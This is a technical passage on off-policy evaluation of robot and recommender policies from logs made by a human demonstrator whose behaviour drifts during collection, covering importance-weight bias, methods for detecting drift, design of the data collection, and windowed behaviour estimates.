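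High-confidence policy improvement turns this estimate into a test. Engineers train a candidate policy on one part of the log and use the rest to estimate its return. They calculate a lower confidence limit from the spread of the weighted returns and release the candidate only if that limit is above the baseline's return minus any margin they accept. This requires no model of the environment. But the confidence limit accounts only for sampling error, so if the denominator of the weights is wrong, adding episodes narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

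### One decision per episode

Companies that place advertisements or rank search results often replace their policies, so their logs mix records from many of them. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares two denominators for such logs. The obvious one is the probability that the policy in force at the time gave to the logged action. The other is the average of all the policies' probabilities for that action, weighted by how many records each policy contributed. A pooled estimate approximates this average.

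Both are unbiased. How often an action is recorded in a given situation depends only on its average probability, so dividing by that average gives each action its correct total, whichever policy produced the records. The pooled rate of 37.5 per cent in the earlier liver-allocation example is a correct denominator for evaluating a new allocation rule on that log, even though it matched neither system.

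The average also avoids extreme weights. Agarwal and colleagues give a toy case with two situations and two actions, where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one 1. The new policy picks the right action 80 per cent of the time. The log holds one record from a poor policy, which is right 20 per cent of the time, and one from a good policy, which is right 90 per cent of the time. When the poor policy chooses correctly, its own probability gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, while the average gives 0.8/0.55, or about 1.5. Using the average reduces the variance of the estimate from 64.27 to 12.43. They prove that the average never gives a higher variance than the policies' own probabilities.

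They also found that deleting the poor policy's record reduces the variance further, to 4.27. Keeping both records but giving the poor policy's very little weight reduces it to 4.19. A beginner's episodes can therefore be worth much less than an expert's for evaluating a skilled policy. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a recommender with 10,000 possible items. There, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose at random.

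Agarwal and colleagues could not say in general whether averaging the denominators or weighting the policies separately is better. On their test data, separate weights did better when the policies differed a lot, and averaging did better when they were similar. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, found an estimator that beats both in large samples. It keeps the averaged denominator, π_avg, and adds a prediction q(x,a) of the reward:

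(1/n) · Σ { [π_new(a|x)/π_avg(a|x)] · (r − q(x,a)) + Σ_a′ π_new(a′|x) · q(x,a′) }

The second part is the reward that the reward model predicts for the new policy, and the first part uses the log to correct the model's errors. Such estimators are doubly robust, because they converge on the right answer if either the denominator or the reward model is correct. Kallus and colleagues prove that no estimator, apart from pathological ones, has a lower variance in large samples. Recording which policy produced each record doesn't lower this limit, and neither does knowing the policies instead of estimating them.

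So when a clinician makes one prescribing decision per patient, an evaluator with plenty of data can ignore collection time in the denominator. In smaller samples, it still helps to know which policy produced each decision. Kallus and colleagues used that information to choose the reward model and cut the error by up to 45 per cent on two sets of handwritten digits converted into decision problems.

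The result depends on each action having the same consequences throughout the log. In the previous section's table, a policy that always uses the fast approach should succeed in 80 per cent of a balanced mix of fresh and tired attempts. The pooled denominator gives an estimate of 86 per cent, because most of the logged fast approaches come from her fresh hours. Separate denominators for fresh and tired attempts give 80 per cent. Kallus and colleagues also assume that the logging policies don't respond to earlier results, and leave adaptive policies for future work.

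### Two decisions per episode

The calculations from here on are illustrations made for this reference, not published results. Suppose an operator chooses left (L) or right (R) twice in each episode. Her first choice doesn't affect the second state, and she earns a reward of 1 for choosing R at step two. She chooses R with probability 0.2 at each step in the early half of the log, and with probability 0.8 in the late half. The new policy always chooses R, so its true value is 1.

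1. Count how often the log contains what the new policy would do. Early episodes are RR with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and late ones with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Over the whole log, that makes 34 per cent.

2. Fit the pooled estimate. At each step, the operator chose R in half of all episodes, so the estimate is 0.5 at both.

3. Multiply the weights. An RR episode gets (1/0.5) × (1/0.5) = 4, and every other episode gets 0, because the new policy would never choose L.

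4. Average. The estimate is 0.34 × 4 × 1 = 1.36, or 36 per cent above the highest reward anyone can earn.

Both pooled probabilities are correct as averages, but multiplying them wrongly treats the two choices as independent. In this log the choices are correlated, because an operator who chose R first was probably in her late phase and likely to choose R again. If the pooled policy had produced the log, only 25 per cent of episodes would be RR.

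Three other ways of weighting give the right answer. One is to ignore step one, which works because the reward depends only on step two and the first choice doesn't affect the second state. Half of all episodes have R at step two, and each of these gets a weight of 2, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

We can also let the second probability depend on the first choice. Of the episodes that begin with R, 80 per cent come from the late phase, so R follows with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The estimated probability of RR is then 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, which equals its share of the log, and the estimate is 0.34/0.34 = 1. This works without recorded dates because the operator's first action gives enough information about her phase to correct the second probability.

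Finally, an evaluator who knows the true probabilities in each phase can use them directly. An early RR episode then gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, and a late one gets 1/0.64 = 1.56. The estimate is again 1, but it is very noisy because a few early episodes have large weights.

| Denominator | Weight of an RR episode | Average estimate | Variance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, step by step | 4 | 1.36 | 3.6 |
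| Pooled, step two only | 2 (also for LR) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Pooled, given the first action | 2.94 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| True probabilities in each phase | 25 early, 1.56 late | 1.00 | 12.3 |

The variances apply when each episode is equally likely to come from either phase. If exactly half of the log comes from each phase, the variance of 1.9 falls to 1.2 and the 12.3 stays the same. Kallus and colleagues prove that fixed proportions have a similar advantage in one-step problems.

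An evaluator can get a variance well below 12.3 by weighting the phases unequally. *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2020) makes one estimate per behaviour policy and combines them to minimise the expected squared error. In the example, the early episodes have a variance of 24 and the late ones 0.56, so giving the late estimate about 98 per cent of the weight brings the overall variance down to 1.1. This works only if the evaluator knows where each phase begins and ends, and what the demonstrator's probabilities were in each.

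### How large the bias gets, and in which direction

Let p₁ and p₂ be the operator's probabilities of making the new policy's choices at steps one and two, and let both vary over collection time. In an example of this kind, the step-by-step pooled estimate equals the true value multiplied by

1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) / (p̄₁ · p̄₂)

where the bars denote averages over the log and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two probabilities rise and fall together. If the operator changes her behaviour at only one of the two steps, the covariance is zero and the estimate is unbiased. For the policy that always chooses R, the factor is 1 + 0.09/0.25 = 1.36. For a policy that chooses L and then R, it is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, although that policy's true value is also 1. Pooling therefore flatters new policies that resemble the demonstrator in one phase, and underrates those that combine an early habit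 with a late one.

The bias grows quickly with the number of steps. If the operator makes ten such choices instead of two and receives the reward after the last one, the estimate for the policy that always chooses R is about 55 instead of 1. In long episodes, even a much smaller change in behaviour can cause a large bias. If her probability of choosing R rises only from 0.45 to 0.55, the estimate is 1.01 after two steps, 1.47 after ten and about 23 after forty. Robot episodes can easily have forty steps, and few operators' probabilities move by less than ten percentage points in ten days.

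A bias like this can cause a worse policy to be certified as an improvement. Suppose that, in the two-step example, R earns 0.8 at step two and L earns 1. The operator then averages 0.96 in the early phase, 0.84 in the late phase and 0.90 over the log. A policy that always chooses R earns 0.80, which is less than the operator averages in either phase. Its estimated return, however, is 0.34 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.09, and with 1,000 episodes the 95 per cent lower confidence limit is about 1.01. With a larger log, the limit would be even further above 0.90. A careful engineer would notice that the estimate exceeds the maximum possible return of 1, or that the average weight is 1.36 when it should be 1, but an automatic comparison with 0.90 would approve the policy.

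### Estimating the behaviour policy from past actions

Conditioning on the first action fixed the two-step example, a technique that Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) had already studied for a different reason in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*. They found that an estimated behaviour policy often gives a more accurate evaluation than the true one, provided it is estimated from the same log used for the evaluation. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability, but the log happens to contain 60 of one and 40 of the other. Weights based on the observed frequencies correct this imbalance, which weights based on the true probabilities would leave in place.

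The log can also contain accidental patterns across steps, which a policy estimate based only on the current state can't remove. Hanna and colleagues let the estimated policy also depend on the previous n states and actions, and compared different values of n in a small environment with five-step episodes. With little data, only the estimate without history did better than using the true policy. With a lot of data, every estimate did better, and the one using the whole history reduced the squared error to practically zero.

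A long history is risky in small samples because most histories then occur only once. If the environment is deterministic and all N logged episodes differ, each has an estimated probability of 1/N. The importance-sampling estimate is then the sum of each logged return times the new policy's probability of producing that episode. If the new policy would produce one of the logged episodes only a tenth of the time, the other nine-tenths count as zero, and the estimate is far too low when returns are positive.

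Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, worked out the theory. For ordinary importance sampling, the expected squared error has two parts. One is a variance divided by the number of episodes, n, and it falls or stays the same as the history gets longer. The other is at most of the order

(k + 1) · C^(2T) · R_max² / (n^(3/2) · ε²)

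where k is the length of the history, T the last step of the episode, C a cap on the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the behaviour policy's, and ε the smallest probability that the fitted policies give to any action. This second part contains the bias. It shrinks faster than the variance as data accumulate, but it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. For C = 2 and T = 10, C^(2T) is about a million. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the length of the history by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for longer histories.

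They also examined three alternatives to ordinary importance sampling:

- Sequential importance sampling weights each reward only by the choices made up to that step. A longer history again lowers the large-sample variance.
- The multi-step doubly robust estimator adds a Q-function, which predicts the return from each state and action onwards. History lowers the variance if the Q-function is wrong and makes no difference in large samples if it is right.
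- Marginalised importance sampling replaces the product of weights with a single ratio, of how often the new policy visits a state-action pair at a given step to how often the behaviour policy does. Here a longer history makes the estimate less accurate, because it brings back the variability of the product.

Results from simulations of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, agreed with the theory for sequential, marginalised and doubly robust estimates with a wrong Q-function.

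### Does the theory apply to a demonstrator who changes?

Strictly speaking, neither paper's results cover a demonstrator who drifts. Zhou and colleagues assume independent episodes from one Markov policy. Hanna and colleagues' notation allows a different policy for each episode, but their results on consistency and variance also assume a single one. Applying either paper's results to a drifting demonstrator is therefore an inference, and history plays a different role there. When the demonstrator is fixed, the estimate without history is already right in large samples, and adding history only reduces noise. If the demonstrator drifts, that estimate stays wrong even in large samples, as with the 1.36 above, so history also has to remove the bias.

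Weights that use the full history of an episode are unbiased if the operator's policy varies from episode to episode but doesn't depend on earlier results. If we treat the whole sequence of choices in an episode as one action, the log resembles a one-step log from many policies. The right denominator is then the average, over all episodes, of the probability that her policy at that time would have made this sequence of choices. By the chain rule of probability, this average is the product of her pooled action probabilities given everything that has happened so far in the episode, which is the denominator that full-history weights use. The variance proof of Agarwal and colleagues also carries over, so when every episode counts equally, these weights are never noisier than weights that use the true probabilities in each phase. That explains why 1.9 is below 12.3 in the table.

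This argument requires the entire history, but a practical estimate uses a short one. In the ten-step version of the example, conditioning on the previous action alone reduces the estimate from 55 to about 3.5, which is still more than three times the true value. One action gives little information about the phase, and the small errors multiply. The argument also weakens if the operator learns from her results, because her average policy then depends on what happened in the log. If she has memory within an episode, the history has to account for this memory as well as her phase.

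Drift affects some alternatives to ordinary importance sampling more than others, even without any history. The table applies each alternative to the original two-step example, using the pooled probability of 0.5.

| Estimator | Estimate (true value 1) | Effect of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | Biases the whole return |
| Sequential | 1.36 | Biases only rewards after the first step |
| Doubly robust, Q-function predicts 0.9 for R at step two | 1.04 | Bias shrinks with the error in the Q-function |
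| Doubly robust, Q-function correct | 1.00 | None |
| Marginalised | 1.00 | None, if the visit ratio is right |

A doubly robust estimate is normally correct if either the weights or the Q-function is correct. When the weights come from a step-by-step pooled estimate, drift makes them wrong, so the evaluation depends on the Q-function. This may be acceptable, because engineers can learn a Q-function from early and late episodes together as long as the environment stays the same.

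Marginalised weights seem the more natural choice for a drifting demonstrator, because their denominator is the average number of visits in the log, which pooling gets right. Kallus and colleagues extend their one-step result to longer problems with an estimator that uses pooled visits and doesn't need the individual policies, although they don't give a formal derivation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, estimate the mixture of several behaviour policies and use it to calculate visit ratios. They report better accuracy than earlier methods in both discrete and continuous environments. Estimating the visit ratio takes one count in the example, but it is harder in a task with cameras and a moving arm, where it requires a model of where the new policy would go. Errors in that model can bias the evaluation even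 if the demonstrator never changes.

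## How can change be detected in a log, and what has to be recorded?

Even a modest drift in the operator's choices can badly bias an evaluation, so engineers should check for drift before they rely on a pooled estimate. They can first compare her early and late actions in the same states, then test whether collection time helps predict her actions, compare the result with shuffled sessions, search for the date of any change, and finally check the importance weights. How much they can conclude depends on what the team recorded during collection. The numbers in the operator example are again illustrative, not published results.

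### The same states, early and late

Action frequencies have to be compared within each state, because a demonstrator who improves visits different states, which makes overall frequencies misleading. For example, an operator might approach fallen cans slowly 80 per cent of the time and upright cans slowly 20 per cent of the time throughout data collection. If fallen cans account for 40 per cent of her approaches early on and only 10 per cent later, her overall share of slow approaches drops from 44 to 26 per cent, although she still chooses her approach in the same way.

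Robot positions rarely repeat exactly, so engineers have to group similar ones. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh clustered nearby states and measured how much the actions varied within each cluster. On robomimic's nut-fitting task, the variance was lower for the weakest operators (0.061) than for a proficient operator (0.073), even though the weak operators grasped different parts of the nut. Policies trained on the weak operators' data succeeded 2 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the proficient operator's data. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that a single-step measure misses differences that only show over several steps. A state-by-state comparison could miss a change of strategy for the same reason.

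Coarse groups also cause false alarms. If "above the can" covers positions 3 cm off-centre early in the log and 1 cm off-centre later, the operator may act differently only because the positions differ.

### Does collection time help to predict her actions?

With many states, engineers can more easily fit two models of the operator, one that uses only the state and one that also uses collection time. They then compare how much probability each model assigns to actions held out from the fitting. If the second model assigns them higher probability, the operator's actions probably depended on when she took them.

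The gain in log-likelihood is small even when the change matters. If the demonstrator closes the gripper in some state with probability 0.60 in the first half of the log and 0.75 in the second, knowing which half a visit comes from raises the average log-likelihood per visit from −0.631 to −0.618. The time-based model must also estimate an extra probability. With fewer than about 20 visits in each half, the error in that estimate outweighs the gain, so the pooled model will tend to predict better even though her behavior has changed.

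The choice of held-out data also matters. Neighbouring episodes share a batch of cans and the operator's mood, and a flexible model can pick up these passing similarities if the held-out episodes are scattered among the others. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated slowly drifting brain signals and unrelated behaviour. The usual significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations, and cross-validation and removing the trend still gave false-positive rates of up to 100 per cent. Testing for a link between two drifting series is a different question, but the mistake of treating neighbouring observations as independent is the same.

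### Shuffle whole sessions

A permutation test compares the gain from the data in its real order with the gains from shuffled orders. If order doesn't matter, shuffled orders should often produce a gain as large as the real one.

Engineers should not shuffle single decisions when testing a log for change. Shuffling single trials also tests whether the trials are independent and identically distributed, so the test can give a significant result merely because neighbouring trials resemble each other (*Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling*, 2011). *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compared four ways of generating reference data for brain recordings. Shuffling single samples gave by far the narrowest range of chance results, which makes ordinary fluctuations look significant.

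The alternative is to keep each day's episodes together in their original order and shuffle the days. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability. Harris recommends at least five sessions for a related test, because five sessions have 120 possible orders. The operator's ten days have 3.6 million, enough to test for a trend across days. If engineers only compare two equal halves, however, the test depends on the number of ways to divide the days, which is 252 for ten days and 20 for six. With six days, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, so the test can never reach 5 per cent. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling in blocks controls false positives even under strong dependence, but unavoidably reduces power.

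Shuffling days can't reveal fatigue, because the order within each day stays the same. To test for fatigue, engineers can calculate the difference between the last 30 cans and the first 30 for each day, then randomly flip the signs of these differences. If time of day has no effect, a rise should be as likely as a fall. Shuffling days also misses an operator who has good and bad days in random order. She isn't stationary, but the actual order of her days doesn't stand out from the shuffled ones. To detect this kind of change, engineers have to compare the variation between days with the variation within them. That requires modelling the dependence between neighbouring episodes, which shuffling whole days avoids.

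### Search for a date

If the order of the days matters, the next step is to find out when the change happened. For each possible split after episode u, out of N episodes, engineers can calculate

C(u) = sqrt( u(N − u)/N² ) · |p̂_after − p̂_before|

where p̂_before and p̂_after are the frequencies of an action in one state on either side of the split. The square root gives less weight to splits near the ends, where one side has little data. The split with the largest C(u) is the estimated change point. Because the search tries many dates, some value will be large by chance, so engineers should repeat the entire search on every shuffled order of days and compare the maxima.

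The search will return a date even if nothing happened on it. When a probability rises steadily and the visits are evenly spread, the difference between "after" and "before" is the same at every split. Only the square root then varies between splits, and it is largest at the middle of the log, so the estimated change point falls there.

### Check the importance weights

The importance weights of any new policy should average 1 if the behaviour probabilities are right and the demonstrator sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, used this to check a log of 103 million advertisements.

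A pooled estimate of a person's policy can pass this check however much the person changed. When engineers calculate the estimate from action counts in the same log, the one-step weights average exactly 1 over the whole log, as long as it contains every action the new policy would take. Engineers should therefore calculate the average separately for early and late episodes. In the previous section's example, where the operator's probability of choosing R rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the one-step weights of the policy that always chooses R average 0.4 early and 1.6 late. The weights for whole episodes average 1.36 instead of 1, which also reveals the problem.

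An average below 1 is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when the recorded probabilities are correct. Lefortier and colleagues had the true probabilities, since a computer had chosen the advertisements, but for banners with two products the weights of a uniformly random policy averaged 0.931, with a 99 per cent interval of ±0.048. Much of the true average comes from rare, very large weights, and few of these had turned up in the sample. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends also checking the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w and is small when a few weights dominate. This helps, but neither figure can reflect very large weights that are missing from the sample.

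### How many visits does a test need?

Take the state where the operator's probability of closing the gripper rises from 0.60 to 0.75. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the standard approximation for the number of visits in each half is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

or about 150. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent.

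This estimate is optimistic because it treats visits as independent. If actions on the same day have a correlation of only 0.02, 30 visits in a day carry as much information as 19 independent ones. Testing many states also increases the number of visits needed. With 50 states and no real change, tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two or three false alarms on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 per cent for each state to prevent them raises the number of visits needed from 150 to about 325.

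A common state easily provides 150 visits. But suppose the can falls over in one episode out of 20, and the operator makes one decision each time about how to recover it. Her 1,000 episodes then contain 25 such decisions in each half, which gives about a 21 per cent chance of detecting the same change. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 6,000 episodes, or 60 working days. For an event that happens once in 100 episodes, it would take 300 working days. Safety often depends on what people do in rare situations like these, where changes in their behaviour are hardest to detect from a log.

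A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the policy is fixed. If the operator closes the gripper on 15 of 25 visits in both halves, the estimated change is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.27 to +0.27. Narrowing that interval to ±0.05 would take about 740 visits in each half. Even a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 inflated a forty-step evaluation by a factor of about 23 in the previous section, and a test with 150 visits in each half would miss a rise of that size more than half the time. Engineers should report the interval and ask whether the largest change inside it would alter their decision.

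### From pattern to cause

Once engineers have found a change, its shape suggests a cause, but other causes can produce the same shape.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What can imitate it | What helps to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change that flattens over days | Practice | Easier tasks later on, or weaker operators dropping out | Repeated reference tasks, and a separate curve for each operator |
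| Decline that resets after breaks | Fatigue | Harder cases late in the session, or motors that heat up | Random task order and random break times |
| Sudden, lasting step | New instruction or equipment | A new strategy, overnight recovery, or relabelled actions | Version records, and comparing mornings with mornings |

If the data shift abruptly at a time when no change was recorded, the easiest check is to ask the operator, who may remember, for example, that she started grasping cans from the side that morning.

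### Did the operator change, or the environment?

The tests so far check for changes in which action the operator chose in a given state. To check for changes in the environment, engineers can compare the results of the same action in the same state early and late in the log, such as how often the can tipped over after a fast approach from a given position. Completion times and returns depend on both the operator and the environment, so engineers can't tell from a trend in either measure which one changed.

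Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for whether the optimal Q-function changes over time in an offline log. This function gives the expected return from each state and action if every later choice is the best possible. It depends on the environment's transitions and rewards, so the test is not a test of the demonstrator, and the paper explicitly allows the behaviour policy to vary over time. The method estimates the Q-function before and after each candidate date, weights the difference much as C(u) does, and uses simulated random noise to work out how large a difference could arise by chance.

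In the main simulations, the test kept false alarms under control and detected sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. In another simulation, it gave too many false alarms when the data began exactly at the change point.

Li and colleagues then applied it to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which sent trainee doctors phone messages encouraging them to be active. Each week, every participant had a one-in-four chance of being randomly assigned to receive these messages, so the behaviour policy was fixed by design. The test still found a change among 141 interns in emergency medicine and signs of at least two among 211 in paediatrics, but none among 125 in family practice. In emergency medicine, a policy trained only on data from after the change was estimated to produce 130 to 170 more steps a day than one trained on all the data. In paediatrics, training on all the data did better by 40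 to 110 steps, possibly because conditions had returned to an earlier state. These estimates come from four weeks of held-out data, and nobody tried the policies on new interns.

This test detects changes in the environment, so it could flag our operator's log because the gripper had worn down, yet miss a complete change in her habits. But as noted earlier, coarse action labels can make her fatigue look like a change in the environment. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) also deals with changing environments by dividing the log into periods, and leaves smooth changes to future work.

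### Designing the collection

Many of these ambiguities are easier to prevent than to resolve. The suggestions below are based on the confounders and the power calculation, not on trials that compared collection schedules.

The operator should start with warm-up episodes that stay out of the training data. The team should save these separately, since they contain the steepest part of her learning curve. A brief introduction isn't enough. The novices in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* had a short session to get used to the controls, and one still made steadily fewer errors over the next 30 episodes.

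After that, the team should randomise the order of tasks, so that dented cans don't all arrive in the afternoon. It can also randomise breaks, for example by drawing each day whether the break comes after the 30th, 50th or 70th can, which gives 59,049 possible schedules over ten days. Engineers can then redraw the schedule many times and check whether her actions fit the real schedule unusually well compared with the redrawn ones. Harris calls this the pseudosession method. It remains valid however much she drifts, because the team knows how the schedule was generated. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recommends more broadly randomising everything you can.

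Reference tasks are episodes with the same can in the same starting position, repeated throughout collection. Ten in the morning, ten at midday and ten at the end of the day add up to 150 in each half of the log, which is the number the power calculation calls for before any allowance for dependence. The team can also stage a rare state by laying a can on its side, which gives them in ten days the visits that would otherwise take 60. A staged state isn't quite the same as a natural one, because an operator who has just knocked a can over may act differently from one who finds it lying there. The operator will also get extra practice at the reference task.

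Each episode needs a few extra fields:

- the operator, the session and the position of the episode in the whole collection
- the time since the last break
- the version of the instructions, the controls and the recording software
- the task, and whether it was a warm-up or reference episode
- any feedback the operator received beforehand.

If privacy rules require false dates, the order of the episodes and the length of the breaks should survive the conversion.

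### Feedback changes the demonstrator

Belkhale and colleagues note that teams can influence demonstrators through prompts or feedback, and several robot studies report that this works. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator assembling gears succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts and took 75 minutes. With force and touch information, the operator succeeded in 93 and took 65 minutes. In *HapticWorld* (2026), operators controlling a simulated robot produced more demonstrations in ten minutes when they could feel resistance, and the data trained better policies. Without resistance, they pressed too hard or too lightly.

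Advice after each episode may change operators as well, though the evidence is thinner. The system in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* checks the video and the robot's movements for problems such as stalling, jerky motion and repeated opening and closing of the gripper. In a separate check on 100 episodes, it caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. On a task that involved passing an object from one robot hand to the other, the one novice who received advice succeeded in 87 per cent of 30 episodes, against 67 and 53 per cent for the two who did not, though one of those two was faster on average. An episode counted as a success only if it had no more than three errors, and the system that gave the advice also identified errors and scored quality, so the novice may partly have learned what the system rewards. With only three people, differences in ability could also explain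 the results.

If the advice works, it makes the demonstrator's policy less stationary and dependent on her earlier results, since each message responds to the previous episode. A team that wants both good demonstrations and a stable baseline could give most of its advice during the warm-up, wait until performance on the reference tasks levels off, and then keep the instructions fixed. If it keeps giving advice during recording, it should store the text of every message with the episode that followed.

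## Do windowed and time-indexed estimates of behaviour repair the guarantee?

If an operator's behaviour changed during collection, engineers can fit the baseline only to her recent episodes, or let the estimate vary with collection time. This can remove most of the error that pooling the whole log causes in states she visits often, but it helps little in rare states. The most attractive version takes the baseline from recent episodes and the model of the environment from the whole log, but the published proofs don't cover it. The calculations about the operator are again illustrations made for this reference, not published results.

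### Five ways to let the estimate change

Take a single decision, whether to close the gripper above the can, and suppose engineers want the operator's probability of closing it at the end of collection. (Her latest behaviour isn't always the right thing to match, but that is a separate question.) They have five main options:

- A last-w window takes the share of closings among her w most recent visits to the state and ignores the rest.
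- Exponential forgetting uses every visit, but a visit that lies k visits back gets the weight λ^k, with λ just below 1.
- Segmentation cuts the log at known or estimated change points and fits one policy to each piece.
- A time-indexed model takes collection time, or the time since the last break, as an input alongside the state.
- A random-walk prior treats her probability at each visit as the previous one plus a small random step, so that large jumps between neighbouring visits are possible but unlikely.

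All five rest on the idea that behaviour close in time is similar. They differ in how they use older data.

### How long should the window be?

Suppose the operator's probability of closing the gripper drifts by v per visit.

1. The visits in a window of length w are on average about w/2 visits old, so their average lags behind her current probability by vw/2.
2. A single choice has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The average of w independent choices has variance σ²/w.
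3. The expected squared error is therefore (vw/2)² + σ²/w. A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second.
4. Setting the derivative, v²w/2 − σ²/w², to zero gives the best length, w* = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3).

If her probability rises by 0.3 over 1,000 visits, and σ² = 0.25, the best window is about 177 visits. The root-mean-square error is then about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the pooled estimate. If the same rise happens over only 40 visits to a rarer state, the best window is about 21 visits and the error is 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the pooled estimate, so the improvement is much smaller.

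If the demonstrator's probability never changed, halving the error would take four times as many visits. It takes eight times as many when that probability rises by 0.3 in total, however many visits there are, because the best window covers a smaller share of the visits as their number grows.

The formula also shows why engineers shouldn't cut the whole log at one date. The best window for the common state covers the last 18 per cent of collection. The rare state has only about seven visits in that window, which give an estimate with a typical error of 0.19, larger than the error from pooling all 40. Rare states need longer windows, but their estimates then reflect older behaviour by the operator than the estimates for common states do.

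Exponential forgetting has the same trade-off between lag and variance. When the weighted average age of the visits is w/2, both match those of a window of length w, so under steady drift λ = 0.989 does about as well as a window of 177 visits. The two methods differ when behaviour jumps. If the operator's probability jumped by 0.3 at 200 visits before the end, the window contains none of the old behaviour, while the exponential estimate is still off by 0.03. If the jump came 100 visits before the end, the window estimate is off by 0.13 and the exponential estimate by 0.10.

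At the end of the log, a random-walk prior works much like exponential forgetting, with λ depending on how large the expected steps are relative to the noise. The prior is more useful for estimating behaviour on earlier days, because it uses visits from both before and after them.

### What if nobody knows how fast she changes?

The best window depends on v, which engineers don't know. The same difficulty arises when the environment changes instead of the demonstrator. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) studied that case in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* and found that even short windows could introduce enough bias to invalidate the resulting confidence intervals.

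One remedy is to use the logged data to choose the window length. Engineers can start with a short window and keep doubling it until the longer window's average differs from the shorter one's by more than two standard errors. In the example with 1,000 visits, this rule almost always selects less than the full log, usually 500 visits (typical error 0.08) and sometimes 250 (typical error 0.05). With 40 visits, it usually selects all of them, because the noise hides the drift.

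Engineers can also compare window lengths on past data by fitting each to the days up to some date and checking how well it predicts the next day's actions. Hüyük and colleagues argue that held-out tests of this kind are impossible with real data from a changing decision-maker, because withholding decisions distorts the history that their method infers. The objection is fair if the aim is to reconstruct the past. Predicting the next day avoids this problem, but it selects windows for how well they predict tomorrow's behaviour, which may differ slightly from today's.

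To make use of old data, Liu and colleagues fit the reward model of a doubly robust estimator to it but calculate the correction only from new data, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier but not biased. To reduce the noise, they fit a constant and a multiplier that adjust the model's predictions to the new rewards. This adds a bias that vanishes as new data accumulate. In simulated recommendation tasks, their method gave narrower valid intervals than sliding windows.

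The idea could be applied to a changing operator, although Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Engineers would fit a policy to her whole log, then use the last day to shift and rescale its probabilities. In the coarse model with 50 states and 4 actions, this means estimating a handful of new parameters instead of 150 new probabilities. But it assumes that she changed in much the same way in every state. The humanoid operators described earlier got faster at flipping an object over but showed no clear trend in flipping it back, which suggests that this assumption is often false.

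### Segments between change points

If behaviour changes suddenly, a window that starts at the change has no lag, but the date of the change is hard to find if nobody recorded it. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* gives an algorithm for finding such dates, again for changing rewards. At each point in the log, the algorithm compares the average reward over the next w rounds with the average over the previous w. It marks the point with the largest difference as a change, removes the neighbouring points, and repeats until no remaining difference reaches a threshold c.

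The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this assigns at most S·w rounds to the wrong segment, where S is the number of segments. The proof requires every segment to be longer than 4w rounds, and the smallest jump Δ to satisfy

Δ/2 ≥ c ≥ sqrt( 2 log(8T/δ) / w )

where T is the total number of rounds.

Suppose the operator's log contains 1,000 visits to a given state, the "reward" is 1 whenever she closes the gripper there, and δ = 0.05. Guaranteeing detection of a 0.3 jump in her probability of closing it would take w = 1,065 visits on each side and segments of more than 4,000 visits. Even a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 would need segments slightly longer than the entire log. The algorithm may work well with much less data, but the theorem can't support a guarantee for a log of this size.

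The same paper tests a hidden Markov model, which allows behaviour to return to an earlier condition. For our operator, the model could pool data from ten tired afternoons instead of treating each as a new segment. It did better in the experiments but has no comparable error bound.

### Collection time as an input

Adding the episode number to the state seems to restore the fixed-policy assumption. "Above the can in episode 412" and "above the can in episode 413" then count as different states. An operator who changes from one episode to the next is therefore stationary by definition, because no state occurs in more than one episode.

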